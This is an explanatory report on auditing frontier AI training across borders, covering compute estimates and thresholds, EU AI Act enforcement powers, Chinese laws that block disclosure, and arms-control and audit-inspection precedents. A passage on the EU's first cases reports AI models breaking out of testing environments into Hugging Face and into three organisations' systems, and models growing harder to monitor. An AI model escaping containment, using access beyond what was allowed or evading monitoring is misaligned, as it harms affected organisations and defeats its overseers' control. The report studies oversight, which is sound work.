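# Auditing AI training runs, code and deployment in countries that do not cooperate

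## What an AI audit has to establish and who can refuse it

An AI audit is an outside check on which models a developer has trained, what went into them, and what the developer does with them afterwards. Arms control specialists call this verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, the claims to check include the size of a training run, which safety tests the developer carried out, the results, and how the finished model is used.

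Some governments already require AI developers to report on their systems, but these reports are of little use if nobody can check them. Checking them requires either the consent of whoever holds the evidence or a method that works without it. Several leading developers work in countries whose governments do not particularly want to admit foreign inspectors. Before choosing a method, inspectors therefore need to know exactly what they would have to establish and who can refuse them.

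### A training run and what goes into it

An AI model consists of code and a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. The code combines an input with the weights, layer after layer, to produce an output. The weights start random. During a training run, a program passes data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions the model becomes useful, and the file of final weights is the product of the run. Running the finished model on new inputs is called inference. A developer may sell inference to customers, keep the model for its own staff (internal deployment), or publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

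Training starts with pre-training on an enormous body of text, which has usually taken most of the computation. Post-training then shapes the model in shorter runs, by training it on selected examples or rewarding good answers. "Fine-tuning" loosely refers to one of these shorter runs, which can start from a copy of somebody else's weights.

A training run needs chips, data, code, people and electricity, and an outsider can find some of these much more easily than others. Data and code are hard to find because they take up little space and copy quickly. Staff know what happened, but may be unwilling or forbidden to tell. Large flows of electricity are visible, but aluminium smelters have them too. Chips are easier to find because frontier training needs thousands of specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, wired together to work on a single job. A set of these chips under one operator's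 control is a cluster, and the building that houses it is a data centre.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board therefore considers computing power, or compute, the most promising place to start. Frontier AI requires it, and large installations are easy to detect. Governments can withhold chips, but they cannot withhold an algorithm that has already spread. Inspectors can measure computing capacity, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also choose compute in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper of the American research organisation RAND. They rule out electricity because it has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms because they leave too small a physical footprint.

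### Measuring the size of a run

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. For a language model of the usual design, a short formula gives the computation in a training run:

C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that software splits the training text into. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more.

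Llama 3.1-405B, which the American company Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models and the computation used to train them, lists the same figure. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only that fraction. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the total that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites from DeepSeek's report.

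To know what to look for, an inspector has to convert a number of operations into chips and days. An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Real runs lose much of that to waiting and moving data, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second is a reasonable working figure. At that rate, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and would finish a run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 9.5 million seconds, or about 110 days. Forty thousand would take about four weeks. Because newer chips are faster, analysts state capacity in H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* does.

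The conversion also works from hardware to computation. The European Union's method for developers multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip, and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips achieve. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on continued training of existing models, applies this method to a stage in which 16 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, ran for 10,674 seconds at 30 per cent utilisation. The result is 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP.

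One of the two calculations uses the model and its data and the other uses the machines, so a verifier can check them against each other, though only roughly. For the largest *Thomson* model, using stage-by-stage utilisation gave a total 2.2 times as high as assuming a flat 30 per cent would have done, mainly because one stage reached 85 per cent. An inspector who knows only the chips and the hours can therefore calculate a firm upper limit, the total at full utilisation, but will be quite uncertain how far below it the true total lies.

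### Four things to establish

Baker and colleagues begin with declarations. Under the arrangement they analyse, every organisation that owns or uses a large amount of AI hardware tells a verifier, the body that checks compliance, what hardware it has and what it did with it. The declaration extends to weights, training data, usage data and code, all of which pass through technology designed to stop the verifier from walking off with them. The inspected party, which may be a company or a state, then has a limited number of ways to cheat. It can lie in the declaration. It can truthfully declare something that breaks the rules and hope that nobody notices. It can run an undeclared job on hardware that the verifier knows about, or use hardware that the verifier has never heard of. The verifier must close off each of these, and so has four things to show:

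1. The inspected party made its declared models, and produced their outputs, in the way it claims.
2. Those models, with their data and code, have the properties that the rules require.
3. Declared work accounts for everything that the known data centres did.
4. No large hidden clusters exist.

If all four hold, no large violation can have taken place, because every use of a chip is either declared or undeclared. In practice, the verifier will be less than certain of each of the four.

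Most AI rules mainly concern the second goal. A rule might require a model to pass tests of whether it would help people make weapons, or forbid training on certain biological sequence data. But a passed test proves nothing about the model a developer uses if the developer submitted a different one, so an audit has to meet the first goal as well.

The third goal is hard because even a large declared run can leave most of a cluster's capacity unexplained. A cluster of 10,000 chips, running all year at the rate given above, performs about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. A declared run the size of Llama 3.1-405B uses less than a third of that. The rest may have gone to serving customers or small experiments, or been left unused, but it would also be enough for eight further runs of 10^25 FLOP. The fourth goal is hard for a different reason, since it requires evidence that something is absent. As Baker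 and colleagues define it, this goal also covers large numbers of chips that one operator has spread across many sites.

Someone who wants to avoid detection will look for the goal with the weakest checks, so the regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly the lowest of the four chances, not their average. Suppose the checks would expose a false declaration 90% of the time, a forbidden property 80% of the time, an undeclared job in a known data centre 70% of the time, and a hidden cluster 20% of the time. A cheat who knows these figures will build the hidden cluster and face a 20% risk of being caught. Better tests of declared models would not change that risk.

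Baker and colleagues caution that routes differ in cost as well as risk, so a developer who cannot buy thousands of chips unnoticed may accept a higher chance of exposure on hardware it already has. A cheat can also combine violations that are each too small to set off an alarm, taking some spare hours from a declared data centre and some from a hidden one. To allow for this, they propose setting the alarm for each goal at half the amount that would count as a violation overall. They also propose six largely independent layers of checks, from features built into chips to whistleblower programmes.

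Their framework is also limited to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. A verifier could use it to check a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because the last few per cent may involve too little computation to detect. Successful verification does not show that a rule was worth having, since a developer may prove that it stayed under a limit on computing operations and still have built something dangerous.

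### Thresholds

Thousands of companies, universities and individuals train AI models, and no inspectorate could visit them all. A compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, reduces the number. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models that probably took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Up to mid-2025, it counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out 22 more. Those 33 came from twelve developers: seven American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. Epoch AI estimated more than 10^26 FLOP for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but it could give no figure for eight of the 33.

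| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | Consequence | Time on 10,000 chips | Models above it, mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2025 treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues | Ban on training | 3 days | More than 33; no exact count | None |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with added duties | 29 days | 33, plus 22 uncertain | 103–306 by end of 2028 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Transparency and incident reporting | 290 days | At least 2 | About 30 by start of 2027; over 200 by 2030 |

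*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, provides the forecast for the EU line, and Epoch AI provides the forecast for the Californian line. Both are extrapolations with wide ranges. For 2027, Epoch AI's low scenario gives about 10 models above 10^26, and its high scenario gives about 80.

Crossing the European or Californian threshold brings paperwork and duties, whereas the treaty proposal would prohibit the training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements and their verification, finds that only four name a figure, and that their thresholds for a ban range from 10^24 to 10^27. The choice of threshold affects which countries' models are covered. DeepSeek-V3's training compute falls between 10^24 and 10^25, so the strictest proposal would have forbidden it, while the EU's presumption does not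 cover it.

A low threshold also gives the verifier far more to do. A thousand chips reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month, which is well below the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to police. This is why the same proposal would require licensing or monitoring for any cluster of more than 16 H100s. At the rate used here, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

All of these thresholds depend on a figure that the developer supplies. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU AI Act nor the 2023 US executive order (since revoked, with a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations) provided an independent technical way to check it. Even a figure reported honestly can mislead in several ways.

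Later training is the clearest case. The largest model in *Thomson* took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP of further training, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold, because its developers started from weights that someone else had already trained. Scher and colleagues try to address this with a separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI does not count such variants separately, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, as one model.

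Distillation works similarly. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the new model's total excludes the computation used to make the stronger model. Splitting a run across sites or legal entities can also keep each reported part under the threshold.

Developers can also get around training thresholds by using more compute at inference. A model can make up for less training by trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer, or by working through long chains of reasoning before it replies. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that does more computation for each answer. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the ratio surely varies by task, but even a much smaller ratio would matter because no existing threshold counts inference.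 The extra computation does have to run on chips, which a verifier might find. *Beyond Training* keeps thresholds as a first screen to identify models that deserve a closer look, which seems the right use for them.

Better algorithms also reach the same capability with less computation each year. If the computation required fell to a third annually, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years and fall below the EU's threshold unnoticed. Meanwhile, rising spending on chips pushes more models over any fixed threshold. A regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering a given capability, but raise it to keep the list of models manageable. The EU's Act allows for updates but contains no formula for them. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot hold back a particular capability forever, but that it can be used to monitor models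 near the frontier, giving time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap to develop.

### Who can refuse

The developer can refuse an audit, but so can cloud companies and governments. Many developers rent their chips, so the operating records may belong to a cloud company, possibly in a third country. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with the full consent of all five, an inspectorate would probably still have to account for most of the world's AI chips. Governments can order companies to allow audits of data centres on their territory, or forbid them to. A government that is not cheating may still have reasons to refuse. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as a data centre's location and capacity can reveal strategic secrets.

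What a verifier can hope to learn depends on which of three situations it is in.

A government with no access has to rely on published papers, released models, trade records, satellite images and whatever its intelligence services bring in. It can use these to look for hidden clusters, and it can test a model that the developer has put on sale or published. It can learn little about what a known data centre did last month, and it can only guess at training computation from a model's performance. When Epoch AI tried its own method for doing this on models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP against a true 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

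Under conditional access, a developer admits the verifier in exchange for permission to sell in the verifier's market. The verifier can then demand documents, and perhaps tests, for the products offered there, which makes the first two goals feasible. The developer can still refuse by staying out of the market. If it does enter, the arrangement covers only the products it offers there, so it need not disclose a model that it uses only internally or supplies only to its own government. Nor can any company vouch that there are no hidden clusters elsewhere in its country.

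Under agreed access, states have consented to inspection, and auditors can in principle pursue all four goals. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can make non-cooperation a violation in itself and let the other parties presume the worst, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. Without an agreement, a refusal proves nothing, because the owner never promised access. An agreement between two states is also not sufficient if a third state outside it hosts enough chips to rent.

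In early December 2026 the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here, had no published agreement of this kind. At their September summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the two governments' nearly identical statements. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement, and classes both as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to include an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before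 release. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They were due to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Scholars have gone further than the governments: Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper with Chinese and Western authors, examine how the two countries might turn shared aims into claims that each could check, and say that the available methods vary in maturity.

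## Using national law to reach a developer abroad

The European Union's AI Act sets legal conditions for access to the EU market. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on that market, wherever the company is based, even if it supplies the model free of charge in the course of business. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text as amended by a regulation of July 2026. The AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the rules on these models since 2 August 2026.

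### What the EU can demand

A developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing a model there. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the developer has drawn up the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years after the release, and gives it to the AI Office on a reasoned request. A representative who has reason to think that the developer is breaking the rules must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. The regulator therefore has a contact and a copy of the documentation in the EU. But the documentation contains what the developer chose to write, and the representative need not have the weights, code or training logs. The fines in Article 101 apply only to the developer, so a representative who ignores violations risks little under that article.

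The documentation describes how the developer trained and tested the model. An annex to the Act also requires it to state the computation used and the known or estimated energy consumption. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the criteria for systemic risk or the developer learns that it will. A notice could arrive before a training run has finished, because 10^25 FLOP of training creates a presumption of systemic risk and developers plan large runs well ahead. If the Commission learns of a model without receiving a notice, it can still classify the model as posing systemic risk.

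Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Each request must include its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the basis for all the others, because the AI Office cannot judge whether a developer meets its duties without reliable information on how it trained the model. But the answers come from the company under scrutiny. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build its own capacity to verify claims about computation and test results.

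The AI Office has some sources of information that the developer does not control. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to a dangerous model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel through which companies that build products on somebody else's model can complain about its developer. These companies may notice that a model behaves differently from how its documentation describes, but they will rarely know anything about the training run.

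If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model. The office may appoint outside experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can require the developer to stop logging what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and prepare for them.

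In principle, this is enough to examine a declared model thoroughly. It is much less useful for the rest of an audit, because the Commission has no power to inspect a model developer's data centres. The July amendments gave the AI Office the power to carry out on-site inspections, but only for certain AI systems (finished products, such as those built into very large search engines), not the underlying models. Where national law requires it, a judge must approve the visit first. These inspection powers also apply only within the EU. Even if a developer grants access to the machines that host one model, that access does not show what the company's other machines did last year. The AI Office therefore has no good way to check whether the declared work accounts for a foreign cluster's whole capacity.

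Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its basic duties or reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be a serious concern. It can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission has made an initial finding that the developer broke the rules.

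As a last step, the Commission may fine a developer under Article 101 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing information or access is itself a ground for a fine, so the Commission need not first prove that the model is dangerous. The ceiling is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, but only €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, which a well-funded laboratory with few sales could treat as a business expense. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission can easily collect the fine if the company has assets in Europe. Otherwise, it would need help from foreign courts, which do not normally collect another government's fines.

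### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents foreign model developers in the EU. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules on AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be truthful. Article 91 contains no option to decline. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026).

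That summer, the AI Office had two specific incidents to ask about. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained access to the systems of three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the EU was investigating. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites that report as saying that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

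The Commission's later questions suggest what was missing. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A company that reports its own accident chooses which events to include, so a regulator who wants the total has to ask for it. Such questions may uncover cases like one Huxiu describes, in which safety experts found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during tests in May and had let training continue.

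*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that, by early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The AI Office was thus still reviewing documents five months after OpenAI's disclosure, even though both companies do business in Europe, had admitted the incidents themselves, and had answered its requests. A developer that wanted to delay the process could presumably make it take much longer.

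### Does the Act cover accidents in testing?

Both companies were testing models when the break-ins happened, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Huxiu reads these exclusions together with the definition of a provider as a company that places a model on the market. On that reading, the duties to document, test, secure and report on a model may not apply while it is still being developed or tested. The commentary calls this a structural gap in a law written with finished models in mind.

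There are decent arguments that the Act applies to models before release. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The duty to give notice when a model *will* cross the threshold also makes little sense if the Act does not apply to models until release. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excuses some models that a company uses only internally but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A recital can guide a court, but it creates no duty by itself.

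The Commission might also make an argument that looks weaker, which is that the research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions and Hugging Face's servers were a real-world setting. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to collect data on whether the system meets the rules, and nobody at OpenAI had planned a trial on Hugging Face.

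If the exclusion is as wide as the companies' defenders suggest, the AI Office can investigate how a developer made a model only once the model is for sale. By then the training run is over, and the developer may have deleted records that nobody had told it to keep.

### How Chinese developers have responded

Much less is public about Chinese developers than about OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The Commission has not published the full list. When it named the first signatories of the EU's code of practice in August 2025, no Chinese developer was among them. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show some other way that it complies. In Huxiu, a lawyer urges Chinese companies to monitor and document all their training and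 testing now, before a regulator compels them to. The advice does not show how many companies have followed it.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot which personal data they collected and whether they trained on it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority called the reply completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then, DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. The regulator punished the companies for refusing, but still did not get the information it had asked for.

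DeepSeek was more accommodating a year later, when it offered Italy's competition authority binding commitments to warn users about false answers, and the authority closed its case. Posting a warning on a website is far easier than giving an account of the training data, so this is weak evidence that the company would accept an audit.

### California and the bills before Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less than the EU does. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning towards that total. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. State officials have no right to demand the weights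 or source code, or to test the model. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including unreleased ones. The EU's Act does not clearly go this far. Huxiu points to an Illinois law that names development itself as a trigger, and sees internal-use assessments and annual third-party audits as indirect ways American states are starting to reach the training process. The main disclosures still come at release. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer is not limited to American companies, but the Attorney General could do little against a Chinese developer without staff or assets in California.

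Three proposals in Congress would go much further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies.

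Evaluators working in the building would be a kind of check that the EU's Act does not include. They could follow a training run as it happened and talk to the engineers, and they might notice that a busy cluster was missing from the declaration. But the government could station them only where American law applies, which rules out Hangzhou and Beijing. The bills would affect a foreign developer mainly through the approval requirement, and only if it wanted to release its model in the United States. Foreign governments would have to trust the American evaluators' findings. None of the proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would need 18 months to start.

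### Laws that forbid disclosure

A developer willing to answer may break the law at home by doing so. China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the approval of the Chinese authorities. The law does not define those bodies. The Chinese word for law enforcement commonly includes the work of administrative regulators, so a cautious company would assume the rule covers the AI Office. Training logs on a server in China count as data stored there. Records the company already keeps in Europe are easier to hand over, which is one practical benefit of making a representative hold a file there.

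A Chinese company has more to lose by breaking Chinese law than EU law, even though the EU's maximum fine is much higher. The EU maximum is never below €15 million, while a company that hands over data without Chinese approval faces at most 5 million yuan (roughly €600,000), even where the consequences are serious. But the Chinese authorities can also close the business or revoke its licence, and they can fine the managers responsible. A company can survive losing its European customers more easily than losing its licence at home.

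China's state-secrets law adds the threat of prison. It covers science, technology and the economy, and unlawfully supplying secrets to an organisation abroad can carry a life sentence in the gravest cases. An engineer who receives a questionnaire from the AI Office cannot always tell whether an answer about a particular cluster or government customer would reveal a state secret, so the safe course is to say nothing until an official has approved the reply. The EU's confidentiality rules may not reassure that official, because Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries under suitable agreements.

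On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology that is already public. A Chinese developer could therefore probably still let European evaluators send questions to its model, but might need a licence to send them the weights or unpublished source code. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

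The AI Act has no exemption for developers whose home country forbids them to disclose the information it requires. The Commission could fine a Chinese developer or exclude its model, but neither step would make the disclosure legal in China. China's Data Security Law allows disclosure with approval, so the decision rests with Chinese officials. American regulators faced the same obstacle when they wanted to inspect Chinese auditing firms, and had to negotiate with Beijing.

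### Where the market gives no leverage

A developer will accept these demands if the market is worth more to it than the secrets it must reveal and the trouble it risks at home. This may well be true for a company with large European sales. Both sides also know that excluding a model would hurt the EU, because every European business that uses the model would lose access to it.

A developer that offers no model in the EU has no duties under the model rules. It doesn't have to appoint a representative, and the Commission has no basis for a request under Article 91. The Act does apply to foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but only the rules for systems apply in that case, not the powers to examine models. If a developer sells an older model in Europe and keeps its best one for its own researchers, the Commission could cite Recital 97 to ask about the better model, but the developer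 could cite the research exclusion to refuse, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is an army or a private contractor. If a developer also sells a civilian version of the same model, the Act covers that version, and the AI Office could examine it and its training. The Office could not examine the weights held by a defence ministry, or ask how much further training they received there.

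Publishing a model's weights also reduces what the Act requires of a foreign developer. A free release in the course of business still counts as placing a model on the market, but developers of genuinely open models do not have to draw up technical documentation or appoint a representative unless the model poses a systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. To obtain more information about a model below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3, the Commission would have to classify it as a systemic risk on other grounds.

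Above the threshold, the full duties apply to open-weight models as well, but the threat of withdrawal is much weaker. The developer can take down its own copy, but everyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it. A developer that earns nothing from European downloads loses little by leaving. It can also state in its terms that the model is not for use in the EU. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a European company that nevertheless builds the model into a product and sells it there takes over the duties of the model's provider. The AI Office could then question a company within its jurisdiction, but that company would know no more about the original training run than anyone else who had downloaded the weights.

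## Getting inspectors into a reluctant country

A regulator can demand documents from a foreign developer that sells in its market, but it can send inspectors into a foreign data centre only if the government there agrees. Governments often refuse, including some with nothing illegal to hide. A few have admitted inspectors after refusing for years, and what those inspectors saw and missed is the best available guide to what AI inspectors could expect.

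### Why a state that complies may still refuse

Two rivals who both stopped building a weapon would keep the same balance of power and save a great deal of money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to this because of a trade-off between transparency and security. A state could prove its good faith by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, so fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why deals are rare. But inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learn how one might attack it. A workable deal needs enough access to expose cheating, but not so much that the other side would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal. Where the trade-off is severe, no level of access satisfies both sides.

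They set out the argument in a model in which one state may try to build a weapon in secret while a rival watches. In each period, an attempt costs the state k and succeeds with probability λ. The rival always notices a success, and notices a failed attempt with probability τ. The state has no reason to cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than under punishment for cheating, and δ, a number below 1, discounts both because they come a period later. The left side is the reward a state that cheats can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

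With the invented values δ = 0.9, S = 2, G = 6 and k = 0.1, a state with a 10 per cent chance of success per period will comply if the rival would catch a failed attempt at least 16 per cent of the time. If better engineers raise the state's chance of success to 20 per cent, the rival must catch at least 43 per cent of failed attempts. A more capable state therefore needs closer monitoring, but it can also tolerate less of it. Such a state could shut the inspectors out and arm quickly, so the rival must offer it more to stay in the deal, which leaves the rival with less to lose by breaking the deal itself.

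How much access the rival needs depends largely on the kind of weapon. Between the world wars, the great powers could limit large warships without inspections because a battleship takes years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. They never managed to limit aircraft, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections might have solved that problem, but Britain did not want them. The head of the Admiralty feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" and that France would stop believing British promises to defend it. A government whose AI industry is weaker than it claims would have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

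The 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests failed partly over inspections. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty the two sides signed that August left underground tests legal.

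Daley applies this history to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a threshold before it starts. Better analysis tools can extract more from satellite images and other evidence that needs no inspectors, but Daley argues that they could also make agreement harder. A series of summary reports on chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. The other side can combine these with data on power consumption, job advertisements and published papers, and can store everything to analyse again years later with better systems. A government that expects this will hand over less, which leaves its rival less certain and likely to ask for more. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then point to the remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify it.

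Nobody has yet negotiated such an agreement, so the argument is untested, and some of the history counts against it. According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers failed to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but succeeded in the similar SALT I talks a few years later because satellites had improved. Still, unlike a photograph of a missile silo, which reveals little besides the silo, a log of chip use can reveal a good deal about how a laboratory works.

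Daley calls his main remedy filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, and the inspected party should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. Technical methods for doing this exist, but nobody has shown that they would withstand a hostile state.

### American inspectors in Chinese audit firms

China has already admitted foreign inspectors to see commercially sensitive records. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator, inspects the accounting firms of companies listed on US exchanges, wherever those firms are, and works in more than 50 jurisdictions. It negotiated for access in China for over a decade without success. In December 2021 it complained that Chinese authorities had said they could allow access only under a cooperation agreement, and had then taken positions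 that kept any agreement from being completed or fully carried out. It formally found that they had prevented it from fully inspecting the registered accounting firms based in mainland China and Hong Kong.

Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, if a foreign government blocked inspections of auditors for three years in a row, companies that used those auditors would lose the right to have their shares traded on American markets. Congress later shortened the period to two years. The threat was credible because it required no new decision by a president, who might have had other priorities with Beijing. In August 2022 the Chinese securities regulator and finance ministry signed a protocol allowing inspections.

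PCAOB (2022), the regulator's own account, lists its three conditions. The PCAOB alone would choose the firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors would see complete working papers, with nothing blacked out, and could keep what they needed. They could also interview anyone who had worked on the audits. To test the protocol, the PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, where they examined eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. The inspectors chose audits of the kind that China had previously refused to show, such as those of large state-owned companies. The Chinese authorities met both deadlines the inspectors set for transferring documents.

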